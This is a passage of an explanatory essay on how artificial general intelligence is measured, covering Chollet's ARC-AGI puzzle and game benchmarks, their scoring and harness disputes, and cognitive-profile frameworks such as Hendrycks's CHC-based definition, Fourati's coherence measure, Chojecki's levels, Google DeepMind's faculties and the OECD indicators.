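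OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play but could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of the public being able to play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet uses the same idea to explain the AI effect. A person has to learn chess, but Deep Blue's engineers had done the learning for it. If he is right, skill at a single task, however hard, can't show that a machine is intelligent, and only a test of learning many new tasks could.

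He ranks systems by how far a situation can differ from earlier ones before they fail.

| Level of generalization | What the system can handle | Chollet's example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing uncertain | A program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possibility |
| Local | New cases of a familiar task | A program that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a wide field | A robot that passes Wozniak's coffee test |
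| Extreme | Entirely new tasks in unfamiliar fields | Humans |

In 2019 François Chollet thought that even the most advanced AI had arguably not reached the broad level of generalization. He wanted test situations to be new to the developers as well as to the system, because a programmer who has seen a test can write the answers into the system, and then the programmer has done the generalizing. The ARC-AGI tests therefore include some secret puzzles.

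### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, the rate at which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. Each task contributes roughly

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}.$$

Generalization difficulty is how much the solution to the real task differs from the simplest program that performs perfectly during practice. It is zero if practice covers everything. Priors are the part of the solution that the system started with. Experience is the new and relevant information it received during practice. The full definition also weights each task by how much people value it, allows for different courses of practice, and averages over a chosen range of tasks.

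Suppose two learners reach the same score at a card game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 100. If each began with knowledge worth 10 rounds, their totals are 20 and 110, and the fast learner is 5.5 times as intelligent on this task. If instead the fast learner's makers had built in knowledge worth 90 rounds and the slow learner started with none, both totals are 100. The fast learner then rates as less intelligent, because the formula also gives less credit for difficulty to a system that starts close to the answer.

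Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, since they depend on Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter's measure does. Legg and Hutter wanted a single scale for every possible agent, but Chollet would compare machines with people only on tasks that people can learn, because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialized. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a set of points but bad at finding the longest.

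A practical test can avoid computing the formula by holding the denominator roughly constant. Everyone gets the same few examples, and the puzzles require only knowledge that people seem to have from infancy. Chollet takes his list of such knowledge from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology. It includes the ideas that objects persist and move as wholes and that some things pursue goals, along with small numbers and basic geometry. The puzzles exclude language and cultural symbols, including arrows.

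### ARC-AGI-1 and 2: puzzles on a grid

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows about three pairs of colored grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as completing a symmetrical pattern or sliding a red shape until it touches a blue one. The test-taker must then apply the rule to a new grid. An answer can have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colors, and every cell must be right. The original rules allowed three attempts, and the score is the percentage of puzzles solved.

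The human baseline came from only three people, all with high IQs, who tried the puzzles separately. Each puzzle was solved by at least one of them. This shows that people can solve the puzzles, but it doesn't establish the average score for ordinary people.

Chollet wrote at the launch that no existing machine learning technique seemed able to approach the test. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20 percent by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models grew enormously over the next four years but still did badly. Scores rose only when systems began to adapt during the test. The best contest entry of 2024 reached 55.5 percent, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The breakthrough that year was to keep training a model on each puzzle's examples. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer, made similar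 progress without that training. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the first version's format, but its puzzles combine several rules or steps. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, up from 30. ARC Prize tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure humans could solve every one. The leading models scored below 10 percent at launch, and the winner of that year's contest, a small model, reached 24 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 percent in July 2026.

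A program can solve some ARC puzzles without a neural network. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes one that searches for short rules built from Core Knowledge concepts. It solved 13 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary computing per puzzle. Chollet had suggested a solver of this general kind in 2019.

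The highest scores are harder to interpret. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's own paper, says that developers may have achieved them, deliberately or not, by training models on similar puzzles. A company can have a model invent such puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, even a secret puzzle is no longer very new to the model. As evidence, the paper quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 on one puzzle. The model correctly translated the digits 3 and 6 into green and magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor its color code. Gemini had clearly been trained on ARC-AGI data, but the quotation can't show how much this raised its score.

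### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

In 2019, Chollet listed all-or-nothing scoring as a weakness of ARC. He suggested letting the test-taker experiment and measuring how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, puts much of this into practice with 135 small games, only 25 of which are public.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. To check that the games differed from each other, the designers tested whether a program that solved two of them could be less than half as long as two separate solutions.

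For the human baseline, ARC Prize brought 486 members of the public to a test center in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. It paid them $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. The slogan that humans can solve 100 percent of the games therefore means that someone solved each game, though most people may have failed some of them.

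The score compares the number of actions a system takes on a level with the number a person takes. ARC Prize ranks the people who completed the level and uses the one in the middle, or just below the middle if the number is even. The efficiency is then squared:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2.$$

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, an AI that also takes 10 scores 100 percent, one that takes 20 scores 25 percent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 percent. An AI that beats the baseline earns a small bonus. The paper's text caps a level's score at 115 percent, but its formula squares 1.15, which makes the cap 132 percent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has one fifteenth of the weight and the last has five fifteenths. A system that finishes only the first four levels, with twice the baseline number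 of actions on each, gets 25 percent of ten fifteenths, or about 17 percent.

A score is therefore not the share of games solved. A model that finished every level with about 3.6 times the human number of actions would score 7.8 percent, yet the newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, took that result to mean that the model solved fewer than one game in ten. A score below 4 percent does mean that the model failed some levels, because ARC Prize stops a model after five times the human number of actions, and a model that finished every level within that limit would score at least 4 percent.

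The baseline is also more demanding than "the average person", because those who gave up on a level don't count toward it.

### From 0.50 to 99.9 percent

All the leading models scored below 1 percent at launch. ARC Prize first used the second-best of the ten players as its baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37 percent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation changed the baseline in April. Under the new scoring, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50 percent and Gemini had 0.40 percent. Because the leader changed with the scoring, differences this small mean little.

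| Model, in order of testing in 2026 | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at launch, as rescored) | Standard | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Standard | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Provider's own | 99.9% |

Specialized programs had earlier done better than the launch models. In a 2025 preview contest with only three hidden games, a program called StochasticGoose scored 12.58 percent. It learned by trial and error which actions would change the picture, then explored as many of them as it could. A program like that cannot answer the grid puzzles of the first two versions, so the three tests are not strictly cumulative. General models have fit the expected order so far. Opus 5, for example, did best on the first version and worst on the third.

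Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them with at least human efficiency. ARC Prize attributed this to stronger reasoning. The Decoder offers another possible explanation. Anthropic developed the model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. In a private test by Guanghan Ning, who used his own puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3 and only tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. This is some evidence that Opus 5 had practiced similar puzzles, though the test doesn't establish what Anthropic trained it on.

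### What a harness changes

A harness is the software around a model that feeds it a task, stores its notes and passes on its actions. A custom harness can contain much of the solution. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent in one game, but in another the model scored 0 with or without it. ARC Prize therefore keeps results from custom harnesses off its official leaderboard. It has also released a harness that scores 100 percent on all the public games by replaying human moves.

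The software project Strands Agents reports in *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* that Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent with the project's own harness. There is reason to be wary of this result. *Schema* (2026), which tests another such agent, explains that researchers generally have access only to the public games, which are easier than the secret ones.

The dispute over Astra concerns memory, a more general issue. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model loses all its reasoning after each action except the notes it writes in its visible reply. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that this handicapped GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI turned on two settings of its own service. One preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and the other summarizes a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol then scored 38.3 percent.

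The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this figure with Sol's official 7.8 percent. That would be nearly a fivefold increase, but OpenAI wrote "tripled" in its title, so the two figures probably come from different sets of games. If so, the claim that Sol beat Opus 5 is also unsupported.

Chollet replied that a harness made for the test is not allowed, but general settings available to every customer are fair as long as the results include the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now reports a second score for each model, using what it calls a Provider Adapter harness, which for Astra means the same two features.

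ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results at six levels of reasoning effort. Its best score was 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter. Memory made more difference than effort, since even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent with the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best Standard result. With the Standard harness, it scored higher at "none" (35.2 percent) than at "low" (17.5 percent). This may be because a model without hidden reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which it keeps.

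The Standard score is the right one for comparing models because ARC Prize gives them all the same minimal set-up. By that measure, Astra doubled Opus 5's record in about six weeks. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that much of the coverage mixed the two set-ups by comparing Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8, a mistake TNW had also made.

The 99.9 percent figure is probably fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the volunteers in San Francisco had no scratch pad but could remember their thoughts between moves. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now reports that the leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game. It had expected machines to need far more exploration than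 people even when they succeeded.

This result has two limits as a measure of learning. First, the score counts only actions in the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that a model can think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set, while a volunteer cost less than $20 a game. Second, the score leaves out priors, which are one of the two terms in the denominator of Chollet's definition. The secret games are deliberately different from the public ones, so training on the public games should help less than it did with the older puzzles. Still, outsiders can't tell how many similar games a company has used in training. Astra needs less experience than people do within a new game, but nobody has shown that it needs less when its training is included.

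*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* also argues that success at these games depends more on perception than on planning. ARC Prize had concluded the opposite from the Duke harness, because a model that couldn't perceive the grid couldn't have scored 97.1 percent. Astra's results suggest that memory was the larger obstacle for that model, since keeping its reasoning was enough to give it a nearly perfect score.

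### A test that moves when someone solves it

ARC Prize introduced a harder version of the test as models closed in on the first, did the same with the second, and is now working on ideas for another. This looks like the moving goalpost that Schaul and colleagues complained about in chess. ARC Prize replies that the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between AI and human-level AGI, and so has to change as that gap does.

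The reply is fair but limited. ARC Prize has a better record than the critics of Deep Blue, because it said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this for Astra. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. On this view, solving them is necessary for AGI but not sufficient.

The publicity sometimes claimed more than Chollet did. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that the foundation said the test would give such a warning. Chollet said that a rapid rise in scores would represent real progress toward AGI, and ARC Prize does describe Astra as a major advance.

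A more serious objection, raised in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, is that the tests may measure skill at one class of abstract puzzle rather than learning more broadly. Chollet admitted in 2019 that he had not established whether scores predict success at anything else. He suggested that a system that solved the tests at human level could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but called the idea highly speculative.

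The evidence since then is mixed. ARC Prize says that the first version was the only test to pinpoint the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, and those models went on to change how people write software. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90 percent on both sets of grid puzzles and only 7.8 percent on the games, which require the same basic concepts. Some of that gap came from the harness, but it suggests that even a very high score on one version does little to predict performance on the next.

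ARC Prize also concedes that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. It is considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself. Either test would be hard to fit to the series' principle that tasks should be easy for humans and hard for AI. Ten members of the public can show that a puzzle is solvable in twenty minutes, but few of them could invent something new in that time.

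## Scoring many abilities at once: cognitive profiles

A cognitive profile gives a system a separate score for each ability instead of a single level. This suits systems that can solve difficult mathematics problems but can't remember what a user told them the day before. It also avoids having to guess whether machines will master mathematics or memory first. But judging whether a system has reached human level still requires deciding how to combine the scores.

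The best-known profile comes from *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published with 32 co-authors in October 2025. The co-authors include deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models. The paper defines AGI as AI that at least matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It also defines other kinds of AI that might arrive before or after AGI, such as Pandemic AI, which could create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and Replacement AI, which would do almost every task better and more cheaply than people.

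### A theory of how people differ

The profile is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which maps human mental abilities and is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It draws on more than a century of test results and on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, if people with large vocabularies usually know a lot of history but are no better than others at imagining how an object looks from behind, then vocabulary and history probably reflect one ability and the task with the object reflects another.

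CHC arranges abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. By the 2000s, nearly all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time followed this structure, explicitly or implicitly. Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, had combined Carroll's model with Cattell and Horn's. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), his list has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six that are physical or sensory, such as smell and touch, and turned the rest into ten domains, each worth 10 points out of 100.

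| Domain | Sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the area of a rectangle inside a quarter-circle | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
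| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier that day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the flat pattern that won't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the color of an image as quickly as possible | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

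The retrieval domain also tests whether a model makes things up. One item asks for the strategy that won Napoleon his South African campaign, which never took place. Both models earned 4 of the 6 points for fluency and none of the 4 for accuracy.

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. Ten came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero, and 17 came from reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4 at storing memories, retrieving them or working quickly. Both models could read, write and calculate fast, but neither scored on the other seven speed tests, which include reacting to a signal and moving a pointer.

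Graders reach these totals by judgment, without a fixed test. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, and anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available. They consider this more robust than a fixed dataset, which rarely covers the whole of an ability. They also advise graders to reword questions, in case a company has trained its model on similar ones. However, two careful graders may reach different totals, so a gap of a few points between systems means little.

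Papers such as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still use the 2025 scores, but some of them are probably out of date. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, which a grader can test with a card-sorting task where the player must infer an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-6 Astra has since shown a related ability by working out the unstated rules of many games in ARC-AGI-3. Adaptation is worth only one point in a hundred, however.

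### One profile, several totals

An average score can hide a complete failure in one ability. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, gives the example of a system that scores 90 percent on speed and zero on long-term memory storage. The speed score adds nine points toward AGI, but Reynolds doubts that a system that can't retain anything new between sessions is generally intelligent at all.

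Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated this objection. They warn that a system with a total score of 90 and no ability to store memories would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, which is an argument against averaging. Averaging matters less for their definition of AGI than for measuring how far other systems have come, because only a system with full marks in every domain reaches 100.

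Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, therefore recalculates the totals under rules that give less credit for strengths when there are serious weaknesses. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent $p$:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p},$$

where $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the scores in the separate domains. At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which for ten domains is the tenth root of their product. At $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores more heavily still, and as $p$ falls further it approaches the minimum.

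The next table applies these rules to GPT-5's profile, with each domain scored from 0 to 100. The last column shows Fourati's hypothetical successor, which scores 30 percent on memory storage and the same as GPT-5 in every other domain.

| Rule | GPT-5 | Hypothetical successor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 57 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 54 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 49 |
| Minimum | 0 | 30 |
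| At least 50 in every domain | Fails in five | Fails in five |

The same improvement in memory raises the average by 3 points and the geometric mean by 54, but does not change the result under the strict pass rule.

The jump in the geometric mean is partly an artifact of the zero. Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, so that one failure doesn't make the whole score zero, and gets a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5. A floor of 1 percent would give 39. The choice of floor is arbitrary because no test can distinguish an ability of one millionth from no ability. The minimum scores in the AI GameStore study had the same problem.

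Fourati's final measure, the average of $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, is less sensitive to this choice. It gives 7 for GPT-4 and 24 for GPT-5, and GPT-5 would still get about 22 with a true zero for memory storage. Fourati starts from an ordinary average of 58 for GPT-5, although its domain scores add up to 57.

Fourati cites scores on other tests as evidence that his measure is more realistic. GPT-5's 24 is closer to the 10 to 18 percent it scored on ARC-AGI-2 than its ordinary average is, and GPT-4's 7 is close to its 6 percent on a hard reasoning test. This is weak support, because percentages on unrelated tests have no common unit and ARC-AGI-2 measures puzzle solving rather than balance between abilities. Claude Opus 5 has since scored 90.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2, but that doesn't show that its memory is nearly as good as its reasoning.

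The choice of tests can matter more than the formula. Fourati also applied his measure to 17 common benchmarks, none of which tests whether a model remembers anything from one day to the next. Gemini 3 Pro scored 67, which makes it look far more balanced than GPT-5 with its 24. Fourati warns that no total can represent progress toward AGI if the tests leave out an essential ability.

A strict rule also becomes harsher as the abilities become narrower. GPT-5 earned 60 percent for auditory processing because it transcribes speech well and has a fairly natural voice. It earned nothing for rhythm, musical judgment or distinguishing the sounds within words, so a geometric mean within the domain would be close to zero. Yet many well-educated adults can hear perfectly well but can't keep a beat. Anyone applying a strict rule first has to decide which weaknesses would prevent a system from functioning.

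### A pass in every family

The entrepreneur and mathematician Przemyslaw Chojecki combines separate scores with named levels in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025). The scale draws on the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilizations by how much energy they can use. Chojecki's levels run from 0, for software that follows a fixed script, to 4, for full AGI. He calls level 3 "Baby AGI" and later adds a level 5 for superintelligence.

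Each level has a gate, a set of minimum scores that a system must meet. The table shows six of the ten axes, all of which run from 0 to 1.

| Axis | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without interruption | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Generality | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Planning | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Memory | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Improving itself | Above 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Coordinating several agents | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

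A system that scored 0.89 for planning and 0.95 on every other axis would miss level 4. A shorter paper, *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025), uses a stricter rule. A system has to pass in every family of tests, and its score for a family is its worst result on any set of tests in that family, so developers can't compensate for a failure by adding easier tests.

The gates also test whether a system can keep and extend its abilities. To reach level 2, it must retain at least 80 percent of its overall score for seven days, without repairs, while the testers change websites and update software. To reach level 3, it must find and install a new kind of tool and then do better on tasks that require it. The testers then disable the tool to check that the gain disappears.

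Chojecki also calculates an overall index, a weighted geometric mean of the axes. The index can't distinguish between systems at levels 0 and 1, because they score zero for self-improvement by definition, and a zero on any axis makes the index zero. A system can also score zero on an ability it has, because Chojecki suggests setting the bottom of an axis at the performance of a well-tuned language model. An excellent agent that only equals this model at planning could therefore get an index of zero.

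Self-improvement is an odd requirement for human-level AI. A system that could do every office job but couldn't improve itself would stay below level 2, though it would probably count as AGI under OpenAI's charter. The levels also changed between Chojecki's two papers, which appeared about two weeks apart. Level 2 is "self-improving AI" in the first and a broadly capable assistant with short-term memory in the second.

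Chojecki proves that a level 3 system will eventually become superintelligent if certain conditions hold. One condition is that every axis below its target keeps rising at some minimum rate. Any system that keeps improving at a minimum rate will reach a finite target, but the theorem does not show that a real system would keep improving. His examples of where current systems fall on the scale are synthetic, so the gates remain untested as a way to rank real systems.

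### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues take a broader view of the mind than CHC. They draw on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as mental tests, and are more cautious about combining scores. Their framework, from March 2026, has eight basic faculties and two that combine them:

- Perception: taking in images, sound and text.
- Generation: producing text, speech and actions.
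- Attention: focusing on what matters and noticing unexpected changes.
- Learning: acquiring new knowledge and skills.
- Memory: keeping information over time, and discarding what is out of date.
- Reasoning: drawing valid conclusions.
- Metacognition: monitoring and controlling one's own thinking.
- Executive functions: planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches.
- Problem solving: finding solutions in particular fields.
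- Social cognition: understanding other people and responding appropriately.

Half of GPT-5's 57 points come from general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. Burnell and colleagues don't treat any of these as a separate faculty. Knowledge is part of memory, for example, so a model that knows a lot could still have a mediocre memory score if it couldn't retain anything new. They also leave out speed, which has a tenth of the weight in *A Definition of AGI*, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They recommend measuring speed alongside every faculty.

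The protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system many tasks that isolate each faculty and differ in format and difficulty. The questions should stay secret, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of people the system beats in each faculty. They should also report the uncertainty, since the same model can give very different answers when it repeats a task.

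This human sample is an important difference from the approach of Hendrycks and colleagues, who judge machines against an idealized well-educated adult. They acknowledge that a score of 100 requires mastering every domain they test, which goes well beyond having a college degree. Burnell and colleagues cite the Hendrycks paper as an example of work without a robust comparison with human performance.

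The profiles resemble Google DeepMind's 2023 levels, and Morris and Legg worked on both. Beating half of the sample corresponds loosely to Competent, and beating 99 percent to Exceptional. But the levels compare a system with skilled adults on "most" tasks, while the new framework highlights systems that beat the median in all ten faculties, so a system could meet either standard without meeting the other.

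Few people would score above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would ($0.5^{10}$). Human abilities tend to be positively correlated, which raises the share. If scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, about one person in eleven would. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the median in even one faculty has "significant cognitive weaknesses", a description that would also fit most people.

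The three profiles in their paper belong to hypothetical systems. The researchers found many useful tests for parts of the framework, such as problem solving and knowledge of the world, but large gaps for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Many of the good tests are public, so models may have trained on the answers. They concluded that existing tests can't reliably measure a system's cognitive abilities. They said Google DeepMind was working with academic researchers on secret tests to fill the gaps.

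Test designers will also have to decide how to treat tools. Burnell and colleagues want to evaluate the whole system, including its built-in software, because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. They admit that this can confuse the results. If a system answers a history question by searching the internet, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory.

Hendrycks and colleagues are less willing to give credit for such aids. They call it a "capability contortion" when a system relies on an enormous working memory because it can't store anything permanently, or looks up facts because it can't recall them reliably. They object that these methods are expensive and break down on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience.

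An assistant might write notes after each conversation and read them the next morning. Burnell and colleagues would probably count the notes as part of its memory. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call them a contortion, but their own test items require only that the system recall yesterday's discussion, which this assistant can do. It would be more consistent to give it the points and then test it on a month of conversations. If the notes are a poor substitute for memory, its performance should get worse as they accumulate.

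### Nine scales from the OECD

The OECD (2025), an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, spent five years developing a profile for policymakers called the AI Capability Indicators. Thirty-two experts wrote the technical report and another 25 reviewed it. The profile has nine scales, each with five levels that lead toward full human equivalence. Three scales concern the physical world: vision, the manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. The other six are: language; social interaction; creativity; problem solving; critical thinking and metacognition; and knowledge, learning, and memory.

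This is a weaker claim about order than a single staged scale requires. A system can be at level 4 for language and level 1 for manipulation, because the levels only have to be in order within each scale. Level 3 for vision isn't necessarily as hard to reach as level 3 for creativity, so an average of the nine levels would mean little.

Experts placed the best systems at level 2 or 3 on every scale. According to the OECD, which calls the scales a beta version, the experts finalized these ratings in November 2024. The ratings therefore predate every model released in 2025 and 2026, and are more useful as a baseline than as a description of current AI.

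The OECD has since published a method for comparing the indicators with job requirements. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that the method covers the same nine domains and includes an AI Capability Gap Index. Comparing an AI system with a particular job avoids some of the problems with averages, because the job determines which weaknesses matter. Suppose a warehouse job requires level 4 for manipulation and level 2 for language, while an AI system is at level 2 for manipulation and level 4 for language. Both average 3, but the system can't do the warehouse job, though it might be well suited to answering customers' letters.

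### Does a map of human differences fit machines?

Hendrycks and colleagues, Burnell and colleagues and the OECD all assume that categories developed for people are useful for describing machines. For CHC this is a bold assumption, because factor analysis detects an ability only if the people tested differ in it. Almost every healthy adult can remember in the afternoon what someone said that morning, so tests for people measure how much they remember, but a machine may be unable to remember any of it. The theory could therefore miss some of a machine's most serious weaknesses, because no healthy person has them.

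Machines can also have combinations of strengths and weaknesses that would be bizarre in a person. GPT-4 earned full marks for writing but none on a test of letters, with questions such as which letter is missing from "do_r". It had trouble because language models receive text in chunks that often contain several letters. For this reason, Burnell and colleagues treat the perception of text as a separate ability, although people perceive text only through senses such as sight or touch.

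The division between short-term and long-term memory may not apply to AI either. CHC makes this division, and *A Definition of AGI* follows it. Burnell and colleagues argue that these mechanisms belong to the human brain and may be irrelevant to AI. They would measure how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately, without assuming it has two kinds of memory.

Some of the tasks in *A Definition of AGI* don't suit people. To earn full marks for visual processing, a system has to produce images and short videos, such as a clip of somebody typing on a keyboard, which no adult can do without a camera or software. A system could therefore match a well-educated adult at everything an adult can do and still score below 100.

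*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* sees an advantage in taking the list of domains from an established theory like CHC, because the people who define AGI then can't revise it to suit the latest model. They still choose the weights, how to adapt human tests and how to combine the scores. In practice, though, researchers do change the list. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) keeps only five of CHC's broad domains and scores each 0, 0.5 or 1. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reduces the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues to two dimensions and assigns vision and hearing to neither.

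These choices affect the score. McGrew's list of 16 treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two domains, which doubles their combined weight. If the two were merged and the resulting nine domains weighted equally, GPT-5 would score 61 instead of 57. Leaving out speed as well, as Burnell and colleagues do, would raise its score to 65. GPT-4 would gain less than one point in either case. Both changes are defensible, and together they raise GPT-5's score by 8 points with no change in its abilities.

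Chojecki rejects human cognition as the basis for defining AGI, because most people define AGI by what a system can achieve. He also expects progress to come from large groups of cooperating agents, for which a society may be a better model than a single mind. But a developer who measures only results can learn that a system failed at a long project without learning whether it forgot the goal, planned badly or misread a message.

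A taxonomy of human cognitive abilities is easiest to defend as a checklist. Testers who use it are less likely to overlook abilities that AI companies have little reason to advertise, and they can compare AI systems with people. Burnell and colleagues claim little more than this. They think some parts of human cognition will probably prove irrelevant to AI, and that machines will probably develop abilities outside the taxonomy. They also say researchers still have to show how a weakness in a given faculty affects performance on real tasks.

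Using the categories to predict what a machine can do requires more evidence. If working memory is a single ability in AI systems, those that do well on one test of it should usually do well on the others. GPT-5's results give some reason to doubt that it is a single ability. The model earned full marks for remembering and rearranging text, a quarter of the marks for images and none for sound.

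## Do general capabilities form one scale?

A single number for general capability makes sense only if systems that do better at one kind of task usually do better at other kinds too. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, and he proposed one underlying quantity, *g*, to explain it. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that correlations between human mental tests average 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance, a measure of how much people's scores differ.

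Researchers can run the same analysis on AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) calls the analogy mathematical rather than cognitive, because the method only looks for patterns in a table of scores. In this tradition, general intelligence is a pattern of correlations rather than a level of ability, so a group of weak models could show it as clearly as a group of strong ones.

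### A common factor in model scores

The first study of this kind, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors instead of one: comprehension, reasoning, and language modeling, which is skill at predicting the next word of a text. Together they explained 82 percent of the variance. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modeling. A single scale can't describe a change that improves one ability and harms another. But the sample was small and the statistical fit was poor. Comprehension also correlated moderately with the other two factors, so a more general factor may lie behind all three.

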